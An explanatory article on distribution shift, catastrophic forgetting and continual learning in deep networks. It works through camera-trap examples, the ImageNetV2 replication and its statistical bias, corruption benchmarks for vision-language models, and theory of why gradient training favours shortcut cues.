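# Distribution Shift, Catastrophic Forgetting and Continual-Learning Benchmarks for Deep Networks

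## What distribution shift and continual learning mean

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a model's earlier abilities after further training on new data. Deep neural networks, which underlie today's image classifiers and language models, are vulnerable to both. A modest change in their inputs can greatly reduce their accuracy, and the obvious remedy, more training, can erase abilities they already had. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with building systems that can keep learning from a changing stream of data without such losses. Continual-learning benchmarks are standard tests of how well systems do this.

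Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a photo when they sense heat or motion. Suppose a conservation group uses labelled photos from its existing cameras to train a network to identify animals, then puts up a new camera in another valley. The new photos differ in light, colour, angle and vegetation, and the animals appear in different proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with practical shifts like this one, turned the situation into a standard test. The test has 203,029 photos from 323 cameras, and the network must choose among 182 species. The photos used to test performance at new locations come from cameras that supplied no training photos.

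### Training and the fixed test set

Write x for a photo and y for the correct species. A distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of input and answer in some setting, here the group's existing cameras. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce its average error on n labelled examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

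Here f is the classifier and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The group wants a small R_P(f), the average of ℓ over all of P, which is the expected penalty on photos it has yet to collect. A large network can memorise its training photos, so its average penalty on them can be lower than R_P(f). Developers therefore hold some examples back from training. A fixed test set is a set of held-out examples that stays the same, so an unchanging model gets a single score on it.

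Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a good reason to trust that score. The error on m held-out examples lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) of the true error rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 photos and 95% confidence, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points, regardless of the network's size. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), the test examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the training data, and independent of the training set itself, for this bound to hold.

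Camera-trap researchers encountered distribution shift early. According to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), most earlier systems used the same camera locations for training and testing, so their scores estimated accuracy only at those locations. A network can do well on such a test by associating a species with the vegetation and lighting of the locations where it usually appears. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) says the field routinely reports accuracy in the high 90s, but warns that almost any new site will bring some loss of accuracy.

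Call the new valley's distribution Q. Test data from P are in-distribution, and test data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, writes the error in the new setting as

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ

where Δ is the price of the change. A held-out score pins down the first term and leaves the second open. No cleverness in training closes the gap in general. If snow never fell on the old cameras, the old photos are equally compatible with any labelling of snowy ones, and a learner that has only those photos cannot guarantee the right choice. Any promise about Q has to rest on an assumption about what P and Q share.

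### Three kinds of shift

The usual classification is based on the two ways to factor a joint distribution: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y). Each type of shift changes one factor, and the first two types keep the other factor fixed.

In covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y|x) = Q(y|x). For example, the new camera may have an infrared flash that makes its pictures grey and grainy, but the correct label for any given picture stays the same. One classifier could in principle be right on both distributions. A trained network may still fail on the new one, because training did little to constrain its outputs for grey, grainy pictures.

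Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, so P(y) ≠ Q(y) while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Foxes look the same in the new valley, but there are many more of them. If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' theorem gives an exact correction, in which Q(y|x) is proportional to P(y|x) × Q(y)/P(y). *Shift Happens* (2021) describes this as a way to adjust a trained classifier without retraining it. Suppose the training photos were half badgers and half foxes, and the network gives a blurred shape a 70% chance of being a badger. In a valley with nine foxes to every badger, the corrected chance is about 21%, so the best guess becomes fox.

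Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, so that P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). (Label shift also changes P(y|x) for ambiguous photos, as the blurred badger shows, but only as a by-product of the new label frequencies.) If the survey's organisers merge "stoat" and "weasel" into a single category, some of the right answers change even though the photos are the same as last year's. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language. A model whose training ended before 2023 may answer "Which team does Messi play for?" with Paris Saint-Germain, when the correct answer to the same question has become Inter Miami.

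A fixed classifier gives only one output for each input, so if the correct label for a photo changes, the classifier must be wrong about that photo before the change, after it, or both. If such photos make up a tenth of the pictures in both periods, the error rates for the two periods must add up to at least 10%, regardless of the architecture or the amount of training data.

The same quantity appears in the best-known bound on error under shift, due to Shai Ben-David and collaborators, which Zhao presents in this form:

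ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ*

The error of classifier h on the target data is at most its error on the source data, plus a measure d of how distinguishable the two sets of inputs are, plus λ*. λ* is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve on both sets. Making the target photos look like the source photos can shrink d, but it doesn't reduce λ* when identical photos need different answers. Adding a date stamp to each photo would help, because the inputs would no longer be identical.

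These categories are more assumptions about a shift than measurements of it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that they can overlap. For example, if every photo identifies its species with certainty, an increase in foxes changes both P(y) and P(x) but neither conditional distribution, so it fits the first two definitions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which studies how to estimate the frequency of each class in new data, concludes that under its assumptions the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. In practice, a new camera usually causes a mixture of shifts.

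### Updating the model

When the classifier does badly in the new valley, the group can label some photos from there and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning updates the weights of an already trained model by training it further on new data, usually a smaller and more specific set. If the group does this every month as the seasons change, and wants the classifier to improve while keeping its earlier abilities, it is doing continual learning, which means learning from data or tasks that arrive in sequence. Much of the research adds the restriction that little or none of the old data remains available.

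Such a system needs both stability, which is keeping what it has learned, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn something new. The two conflict because the same weights serve old and new tasks. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) traces this dilemma to work by Stephen Grossberg in 1980. A model can also lose plasticity without forgetting. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines whether a model can, after long training, still improve on a new target within a fixed training budget. Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in that ability.

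Stability allows some changes to what a network has learned. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, count a change as harmful only if it damages an ability that still applies or may be needed again. Overwriting a fact that has become false is good learning. They also distinguish forgetting from failing to recognise the current task. If the same observation calls for different actions under two goals, a system may retain both skills and still choose the wrong action. A network that is never updated is perfectly stable but has no plasticity, so a high retention score means little without evidence that the system also learned something new.

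It is easy to confuse a frozen model that meets new data with an updated model that meets old data. Both produce a fall in accuracy. Invented figures for the conservation group keep them apart:

| Accuracy on | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Photos from the old cameras | 90% | 75% |
| Photos from the new camera | 70% | 88% |

The weights are the same throughout the first column, so the 20-point drop comes from the change in data, which is distribution shift. The data are the same across the top row, so the 15-point drop comes from the change in weights, which is forgetting. The 18-point gain in the bottom row comes from learning. Testing the fine-tuned model only on the new camera would miss the drop on the old ones.

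Fine-tuning a model on newly collected data can make it perform worse on later data. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 cameras over time, because the scene in front of a fixed camera changes as leaves fall and animals migrate. They started from BioCLIP 2, a large pretrained model of biological images. At each interval, they fine-tuned it on all the labelled photos collected so far from a camera, then scored it on the next interval. Across 20 representative cameras, the original model averaged 75.8%, and plain fine-tuning lowered the average to 53.2%.

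Every earlier photo from the site stayed in the training set, so a lack of old data cannot explain the result. Jeon and colleagues attribute it to changes from one interval to the next and to imbalanced data, since the two most common species supply about 71% of the images at an average camera. A method that trains a small set of added weights and corrects for the imbalance reached 82.2%. A reference model trained on photos from every interval, including future ones, reached 90.4%.

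They also stopped the updates partway on eight cameras with more than a year of photos, then tested the frozen model on all later photos. Accuracy was 76.2% with no local training, 73.1% after the first quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters. Each figure covers a different period, so part of the rise may come from easier photos. Still, the early drop suggests that updating a model may not always be better than leaving it unchanged.

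### Resisting a shift and recovering from it

A system can cope with change in two ways. It can resist, keeping its accuracy on the new data before it has learned anything from them, or it can recover, in which case its accuracy falls and then rises again as it learns. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) measures these separately, as "immediate generalization" and "adaptation". Its adaptation score covers final performance and recovery time, and the paper reports the immediate drop in performance separately. In the table above, the 70% measures resistance and the climb to 88% measures recovery, though the recovery result is incomplete without the number of labelled photos it took.

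Resistance to distribution shift and the ability to learn from new data do not imply each other. A network with very broad training may lose little accuracy when the camera changes, yet have no way to learn from the new images. Another network may fail on the first day but learn quickly enough to recover within a week. When the correct answers for the same inputs change, resistance is impossible, and the system has to get the new information from somewhere.

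Some benchmarks test generalization and adaptation separately. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test for robot-control models, changes some conditions before the robot starts, to measure out-of-distribution generalization, and others in the middle of a task, to measure adaptation and recovery. Passing the mid-task tests does not prove that the model learned, since a fixed controller that tolerates the disturbance would also pass. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) notes that a fall in accuracy over time may mean either that the model is failing to adapt or that the data have become harder for any model. For example, a foggy season would lower the score of a classifier even if it had adapted well.

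A model can recover without any change to its weights. A language model's output depends on both its weights and its context, the text it receives as input, so adding a few worked examples or a retrieved document to the context can change its answers. The effect disappears when that text is removed, unless the surrounding software stores the information and supplies it again.

A model can adapt through changes to its weights, called learning in weights, or through text supplied to it, called learning in context. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model systems that run for long periods, reports that these systems adapt mostly through stored notes, records of experience and libraries of skills, and that they still face the trade-off between stability and plasticity in this external memory.

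Stability has a slightly different meaning in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), which tests systems of this kind on tasks whose rules change from one variant to the next. The benchmark measures how much past experience raises a system's score. It counts the benefit on the first task of a new variant as stability, because only older knowledge can help there, and the benefit on later tasks within the variant, once feedback has arrived, as plasticity. Stability here means carrying useful knowledge into a new variant, whereas for the camera-trap classifier it meant still recognising the animals at the old sites.

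## How far accuracy falls when the inputs change slightly

Moving to a new camera site changes many things about the photos at once. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of a much smaller change in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories that was for years the main benchmark for image classifiers. They used the same source and procedure as for the original test set, then ran old models on the new photos. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photos, ten per category.

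### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

The original ImageNet team gathered candidate photos from sites such as Flickr, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that matched each label. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps. They took candidates from Flickr that were uploaded in about the same period, and showed workers grids of 48 photos with instructions to select every one that contained, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each photo. A photo's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the labelled object. The team also mixed photos from the original test set into the grids, so that they could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in the original and draw new photos in the same proportions.

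They then ran a decade's worth of classifiers on the replica, and every one did worse than on the original photos. Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the original photos fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses, the best model lost 6 points, equal to about five years of progress in the field. The ranking hardly changed, though. The top model fell to third, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

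To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. Write S for the old test set and P for the distribution behind it, S′ for the new test set and Q for the distribution behind that, and A for a model's accuracy on each. Then

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_P) + (A_P − A_Q) + (A_Q − A_S′)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old score overstates the model's accuracy. Developers had tuned and compared classifiers on the same test photos for almost ten years, so they may have favoured models that happened to suit those photos. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the old collection and the new one. The third is the generalization gap, the chance variation from picking 10,000 new photos.

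Luck cannot account for the drop, which is many times the sampling margin for a test of 10,000 photos.

Later models gained about 1.1 points on the new photos for every point they gained on the old test. If adaptivity, or tuning to the test set, had caused the drop in accuracy, these models should have gained less on the new photos than on the old ones, because they had gone through more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concede that comparisons among models would not reveal the effect if tuning caused the same fixed drop in every model.

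A further experiment made the remaining explanation, the distribution gap, plausible. The team drew three test sets from one pool of candidate photos, removed mislabelled photos by hand, and varied only how strongly the selection favoured photos that many workers had picked.

| How the team chose the photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
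| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-selected photos per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by about 14 points across the three sets of photos, roughly the full range among the study's convolutional networks, excluding AlexNet and its equivalents. Small choices about which correctly labeled photos to keep therefore affected accuracy about as much as years of model design.

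In the same grids, the original test photos had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched replica should have been no harder than the original, and perhaps a little easier. The models still lost almost 12 points on it. Recht and colleagues conjectured that small variations in the human labelling caused the drop, but could not say which ones.

### A bias in the replication

The explanation is largely statistical. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that ten workers give only a noisy estimate of a photo's true selection frequency, so matching two collections on that estimate does not match their true frequencies.

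Their analogy uses coins. Pile A holds rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B holds fair ones. Someone looking for coins in B that match those in A flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but over the next ten flips they will average five heads.

The Flickr candidates probably had lower true selection frequencies than ImageNet's photos, which had already passed a quality filter, because the candidates came almost directly from a search. Suppose eight out of ten workers select a candidate. Since mediocre candidates are common, there is a good chance that this photo is mediocre and received eight votes by chance. An ImageNet photo with eight votes is more likely to have a true selection frequency that high. Pairing the two therefore tends to put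 a harder photo into the replica. The errors don't cancel because they go in the same direction across the whole dataset.

Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of the effect in a simplified model. Let the true selection frequencies of Flickr photos follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and let those of ImageNet photos follow Beta(α + 1, β), which sits a little higher. If n workers judge each photo, the replica's distribution is a blend:

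n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the replica is about 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr. Forty workers would raise the ImageNet share to 91%, but no finite number of workers would make the replica match ImageNet exactly.

They then showed the photos from the replica, along with a sample of the originals, to new workers, 40 per photo. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the replica. Both are higher than the 2019 figures, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers more strictly, but the replica's average was now about 5 points lower than the originals', where in 2019 it had been 2 points higher. They also repeated the matching on the raw 2019 data, using five of the original workers per photo instead of ten. The loss of accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected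 if noise was causing it.

The last step was to estimate how the models would have scored on a replica whose photos were truly as recognisable as the originals. Reweighting the replica using the new 40-worker measurements reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, but noise in those measurements left some bias. A standard correction that estimates this bias by leaving out one worker at a time reduced the drop to 4.6 points. The final estimate, which accounts for the noise explicitly, was 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Differences in recognisability therefore explained about 8.1 of the original 11.7 points.

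This weakens the best-known evidence for sharp degradation, although the classifiers did get about 12 points fewer right on the new photos. The distribution gap is still the leading explanation, since differences between the two collections are now known to cause most of the loss. But the two test sets weren't equally hard, and the result had seemed alarming because they were supposed to be. On photos of equal difficulty, the loss is probably between 2 and 5 points, and some of that could still come from years of tuning to the old test set.

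The results still show that the models are sensitive to small changes in the data. A difference of under 5 points in how often people select the photos was enough to lower the models' accuracy by about 8 points, even though all the photos had correct labels. A user who collects new photos with ordinary care could easily introduce a difference of that size without noticing.

### Altering the same images

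Another approach avoids the matching problem by altering the test images. Each altered photo can be compared with its original, so any change in accuracy comes from the alteration. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, made this approach standard. It contains ImageNet photos altered with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions at several levels of severity. For each type of corruption, a model's error rates are summed over the severities and divided by the same sum for a reference model, AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios. Because the ratios use total errors, a model can improve its score just by being more accurate on clean photos.

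Adding up the severities also hides where a model begins to fail. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) examined each level separately in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with no noise or very faint noise, then tested them on ten evenly spaced noise levels. The models that did best at level four lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on average at level five. Under ordinary training, the accuracy of the best small networks at level four fell from 77.8% to 47.7% and then to 26.5% over the next two levels. A much larger network, ResNet-50, stayed accurate at higher noise levels, but its accuracy then fell just as steeply, from 97.4% to 84.0% to 54.8%. Li and colleagues also found that CLIP, a large model pretrained on captioned images, could reach near-perfect accuracy on a new task and still lose far more than a network trained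 from scratch when the new images shifted mildly in a way its pretraining had rarely covered.

Those are small networks and old tasks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) tested 11 more recent vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. The models have freely available weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters, and they come from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. The benchmark has 42 alterations at three severities each and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, which makes 133 altered settings. The main results are averages over nine of the models on 869 questions from MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding on which those nine score between 85% and 91% with unaltered images.

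Depending on the model, about 65% to 90% of the 42 mild settings lowered accuracy by no more than one point, but a few lowered it much more. Mild glass blur, which distorts fine detail as textured glass does, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while strongly darkening the picture lowered it by only 1.6. Each model's worst mild setting lowered its accuracy by between 6 and 11 points.

Strong alterations that resample or warp the image caused the largest losses in accuracy, from 26 to 34 points across the nine models. For comparison, Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without the image, which lowered accuracy by 47 points on average. The most harmful alteration, a strong form of resampling, therefore removed about two-thirds of the benefit of seeing the image. Across all the mild settings, the average loss was 1.6% of that benefit, or less than one point.

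Larger models were not reliably more robust. The share of settings that reduced a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean value ranged from 3.8% to 9.8%, and the smallest and largest Qwen models tied for the lowest share. Saxena and colleagues suspect that warping and resampling do more damage than darkening because these models cut images into small patches. Warping and resampling disturb the shapes within a patch, whereas darkening leaves them intact. The researchers did not test this hypothesis by changing the architecture.

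Glass blur lowered accuracy more in its mild form than in its strong one, so the labels "mild" and "strong" may not fit that alteration well. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points and mirroring it by 6.9, but part of those losses may be correct answers marked as errors. The benchmark keeps the original answer key, and a question about which object is on the left has a different correct answer when the picture is mirrored.

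The drop in accuracy also depends on the questions. On MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level problems, seeing the image raised the models' accuracy by only about 12 points, and no alteration lowered any of the nine models' accuracy by more than 14.5 points. One small Qwen model did slightly better on altered images than on clean ones. A model that mostly ignores an image loses little accuracy when the image is altered, so a small drop can indicate weak vision as easily as robustness.

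Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* that a fall in accuracy equals the share of images that the model newly gets wrong minus the share it newly gets right. If blur spoils 40 answers out of 1,000 and fixes 35 others, accuracy falls by half a point, but 75 answers have changed. Someone who relies on the answer for one particular image would care about the 40 that became wrong.

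Wei and colleagues also tested whether digital alterations to photos predict the effects of physical ones. They compared how 44 image classifiers handled digitally corrupted photos and the same photos rephotographed from a screen or a print. For each classifier, they ranked the photos by its confidence in the right answer under digital corruption. The fifth with the lowest confidence contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. When they ranked by confidence on the clean photo instead, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%. Digital corruption therefore gives some information about real conditions, but it predicts failures only modestly better than confidence on the clean photo does.

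### Frontier models on easy questions

The strongest commercial models are well ahead of the ones in VLM-RobustBench. The most recent evidence on these stronger models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of consistency on easy questions that Google researchers published in November. It has 544 short prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions of a task. One prompt shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the prompts include an image, and Google keeps 432 of the 544 private so that developers cannot train on them.

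The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% on a lenient score that allows four tries. Kelly and colleagues also computed a strict score, which requires a model to be right on every repeated try and on all the prompt versions in a family. The five models averaged 85.8% on the strict score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the strict score was between 7.6 and 80.1 points lower than the lenient one.

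Repetition alone can explain some of the fall from about 97% to 86%, because the strict score requires a model to be right four times in a row as well as to handle small changes to the question. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, even if the question never changes. The exam therefore shows that the best models are inconsistent on easy material, but the headline figures do not separate sensitivity to small changes from ordinary randomness in the answers.

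The distinction may not matter much to someone using the model. Rojas points out that small error rates compound when a system works through many steps on its own. If each step is 97% accurate and errors are again independent, a 23-step task fails more often than it succeeds.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. In most of these, the models misjudged positions, directions or paths, or miscounted objects. More reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols. The smaller models in VLM-RobustBench had similar trouble with spatial detail, so the weakness has not disappeared with scale.

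How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions affects what the scores mean. Each family started from a seed question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, in May and June 2026. The failure also had to look absurd for such a capable system. A random sample of easy questions would produce higher scores, and the exam doesn't measure how often such failures occur in everyday use. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. The selection may explain some of that progress, since questions chosen because last spring's models got them wrong will tend to make those models look worse than their successors.

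### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets of text

The same issue arises with text, where the change can be as simple as a different source. Companies that deploy language models often use a second, smaller classifier to flag malicious prompts. Developers usually train such classifiers on a mixture of public datasets and test them on held-out examples from the same mixture. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares that practice with a stricter test. Fomin assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, about 47% of them malicious, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations as it read each prompt. For the stricter test, he left one whole dataset out of training, tested the classifier on it, and repeated this for every dataset.

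He measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on the strict test. The classifier therefore misranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 on familiar datasets and 88 in 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. Across the four language models in the main comparison, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on the strict test.

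Results for individual datasets vary widely around the averages. On the six datasets that come with an official test portion, accuracy was between 1 and 25 points lower when the classifier had not been trained on that dataset. Part of the gap arises because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can succeed by recognising where a prompt comes from. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut. But the weighted gap was still 12.5 points for five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

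A new dataset is a bigger change than a slightly blurred photo, since it may contain kinds of malicious prompt that the other datasets lack, and Fomin's gap includes the effect of those new kinds. Anyone deploying a filter should expect this change, because people who write malicious prompts have no reason to imitate the training data.

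## Why training favours cues that fail on new data

A shortcut is a cue, such as the vegetation around an animal or the source of a prompt, that predicts the answer in the training data but not after the distribution shifts. Training sometimes favours a shortcut because it is the best cue the network has, so any good learner would use it. In other cases a more reliable cue is available, but the network learns the shortcut first because it is easier.

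### When the shortcut is the best guide

Suppose the conservation group trains a network to tell foxes from badgers, using equal numbers of photos of each. The background, grass or woodland, matches the species in 95% of the photos. The network also detects the animal's shape, but many photos are dark or blurred, so it gets the shape right only 90% of the time. Assume that, for each species, errors in one cue are independent of errors in the other.

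Bayes' theorem then gives the best way to combine the cues. Each one casts a vote with weight log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often it is right:

background: log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

shape: log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

The best classifier for the training data gives the background more weight than shape, so it always predicts the class the background indicates, even when shape indicates another. Shape affects only its confidence. The classifier is 95% accurate, and it will score about the same on a held-out test set from the same cameras.

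Suppose the group then moves to a valley where the background matches the species only 60% of the time, while shape is as reliable as before.

| | Share of training photos | Classifier is right | Share of new photos | Classifier is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 86% | 99% | 58% | 93% |
| Cues disagree | 14% | 68% | 42% | 14% |

Accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, while shape alone would still give 90%. Where the cues disagree, the classifier's predictions have a stated confidence of 68%, but only 14% of them are now correct. A developer choosing by accuracy on the original test set would still have rejected a shape-only classifier, because it would have scored five points lower.

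D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because accuracy on the training distribution conflicts with good behaviour elsewhere. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already thought cancerous, perhaps using information missing from the photos. The most accurate classifier for those photos would have to use the ink, even though new patients would not have it.

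A better training algorithm doesn't help if its only goal is accuracy on the training distribution, but reading shape more accurately would. If the network read shape correctly 99% of the time, the weight on shape would rise to 4.60, which is more than the weight on the background, and accuracy would be 99% in both valleys. The photos may well contain enough detail for this, but training won't necessarily find it.

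### Why a network can ignore a more reliable cue

Networks learn by gradient descent. Each step computes how a small change to each weight would affect the average penalty, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples. SGD has no rule for preferring the most reliable cue, so it strengthens whichever cues reduce the penalty fastest from the current weights.

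Many everyday tasks have a fully reliable cue, but networks learn shortcuts on them anyway, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. The standard example is classifying hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Each photo shows the person's hair, so the best classifier needs to look only at that. But about 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, and networks trained on it do badly on blond men, probably because they use gender to predict hair colour.

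Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data to measure how strong this preference for simple cues, called simplicity bias, can be. They defined a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. One cue needs a single piece because high values mean one class and low values the other. The harder cues alternate between the classes in five or seven bands, so they need four or six pieces.

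Shuffling a cue's values among the test examples destroys its connection with the label, so a drop in performance shows that the trained network used that cue. In experiments, shuffling the simple cue reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the harder cues at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and each predicted the label perfectly. The networks could learn the harder cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent.

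The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photo of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photo of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use the digits and ignore the vehicles, although one of them could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle photos.

In a further test, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time and each of the harder ones was always right. The networks still relied entirely on the simple cue, and scored about 95% on held-out data when 100% was possible. Following the 95% cue was the best policy for the training distribution in the fox and badger example, but here it reduced accuracy even without any shift. Accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and nearly 100%, so the networks had presumably memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a harder cue that explained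 them.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of this preference. Puli and colleagues attribute it to gradient training's tendency to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. In their linear model, maximising the margin leads to reliance on the shortcut, and aiming for equal margins on all examples removes that reliance. Shah and colleagues' networks, however, ended up with smaller margins than a boundary using every cue would have given. Both results may be right, since they come from different models, but a large margin cannot be the general cause.

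### A proof for the XOR problem

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves that a network can learn a shortcut instead of a perfect rule, and shows how. Each example in the model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them to learn the rule. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

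The network has one layer of hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Four such units are enough for a perfect classifier:

f(x) = ½ (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

This equals the label for every example and ignores the shortcut. The network can therefore represent the correct solution, and the data contain all the information needed to learn it.

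Training starts from small random weights of size θ and uses SGD with step size η. At first, the weight on the shortcut grows by roughly η|w| + ηθ per step, where w is the weight's current value. The weight on the XOR combination grows by at most about η|w| + ηθ/√d, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of inputs. The first term grows both weights at a similar proportional rate, but the second term is much larger for the shortcut. With 10,000 inputs, it is about 100 times larger, and the shortcut soon determines nearly every answer.

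Learning the shortcut then makes it harder for the network to learn the real rule. Each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability the network still gives the wrong answer. Once the shortcut has made the network confident about the majority examples, they have almost no further effect. The exceptions still have a strong effect, but the theorem assumes they are very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows.

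Under that assumption, with large batches and suitable step sizes, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on the exceptions. This happens after roughly as many steps as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut, a number Margalit Glasgow established in 2024.

The theorem describes the network at that point in training, and doesn't rule out later improvement. If the shortcut fails at a constant rate, its influence should level off at log((1 − λ)/λ), which is the weight from the fox and badger example: 2.94 for a cue that is right 95% of the time. At that level, the rare exceptions together affect the weights as much as the majority does, and the XOR weight can keep growing. In a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that it grows at a rate proportional to

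2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.28 for a 95% shortcut and 0.09 for a 99% one, so the better shortcut delays learning of the real rule about three times as long. In the simulations with 100 inputs, a shortcut that failed 10% of the time kept the XOR weight small. When the shortcut failed often enough, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

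Much remains unproved for real networks. The theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer, inputs of +1 and −1, and data with one real rule and one shortcut. It assumes that every batch contains new examples, whereas most image classifiers are trained on the same photos many times. It also assumes small random starting weights, so it does not cover pretrained models, which may already detect the harder cue.

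Experiments show a similar order of learning in ordinary networks. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the answer. The network learned the colours quickly and came to rely mainly on the digits' shapes only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the bias towards colour, and smaller batches weakened it.

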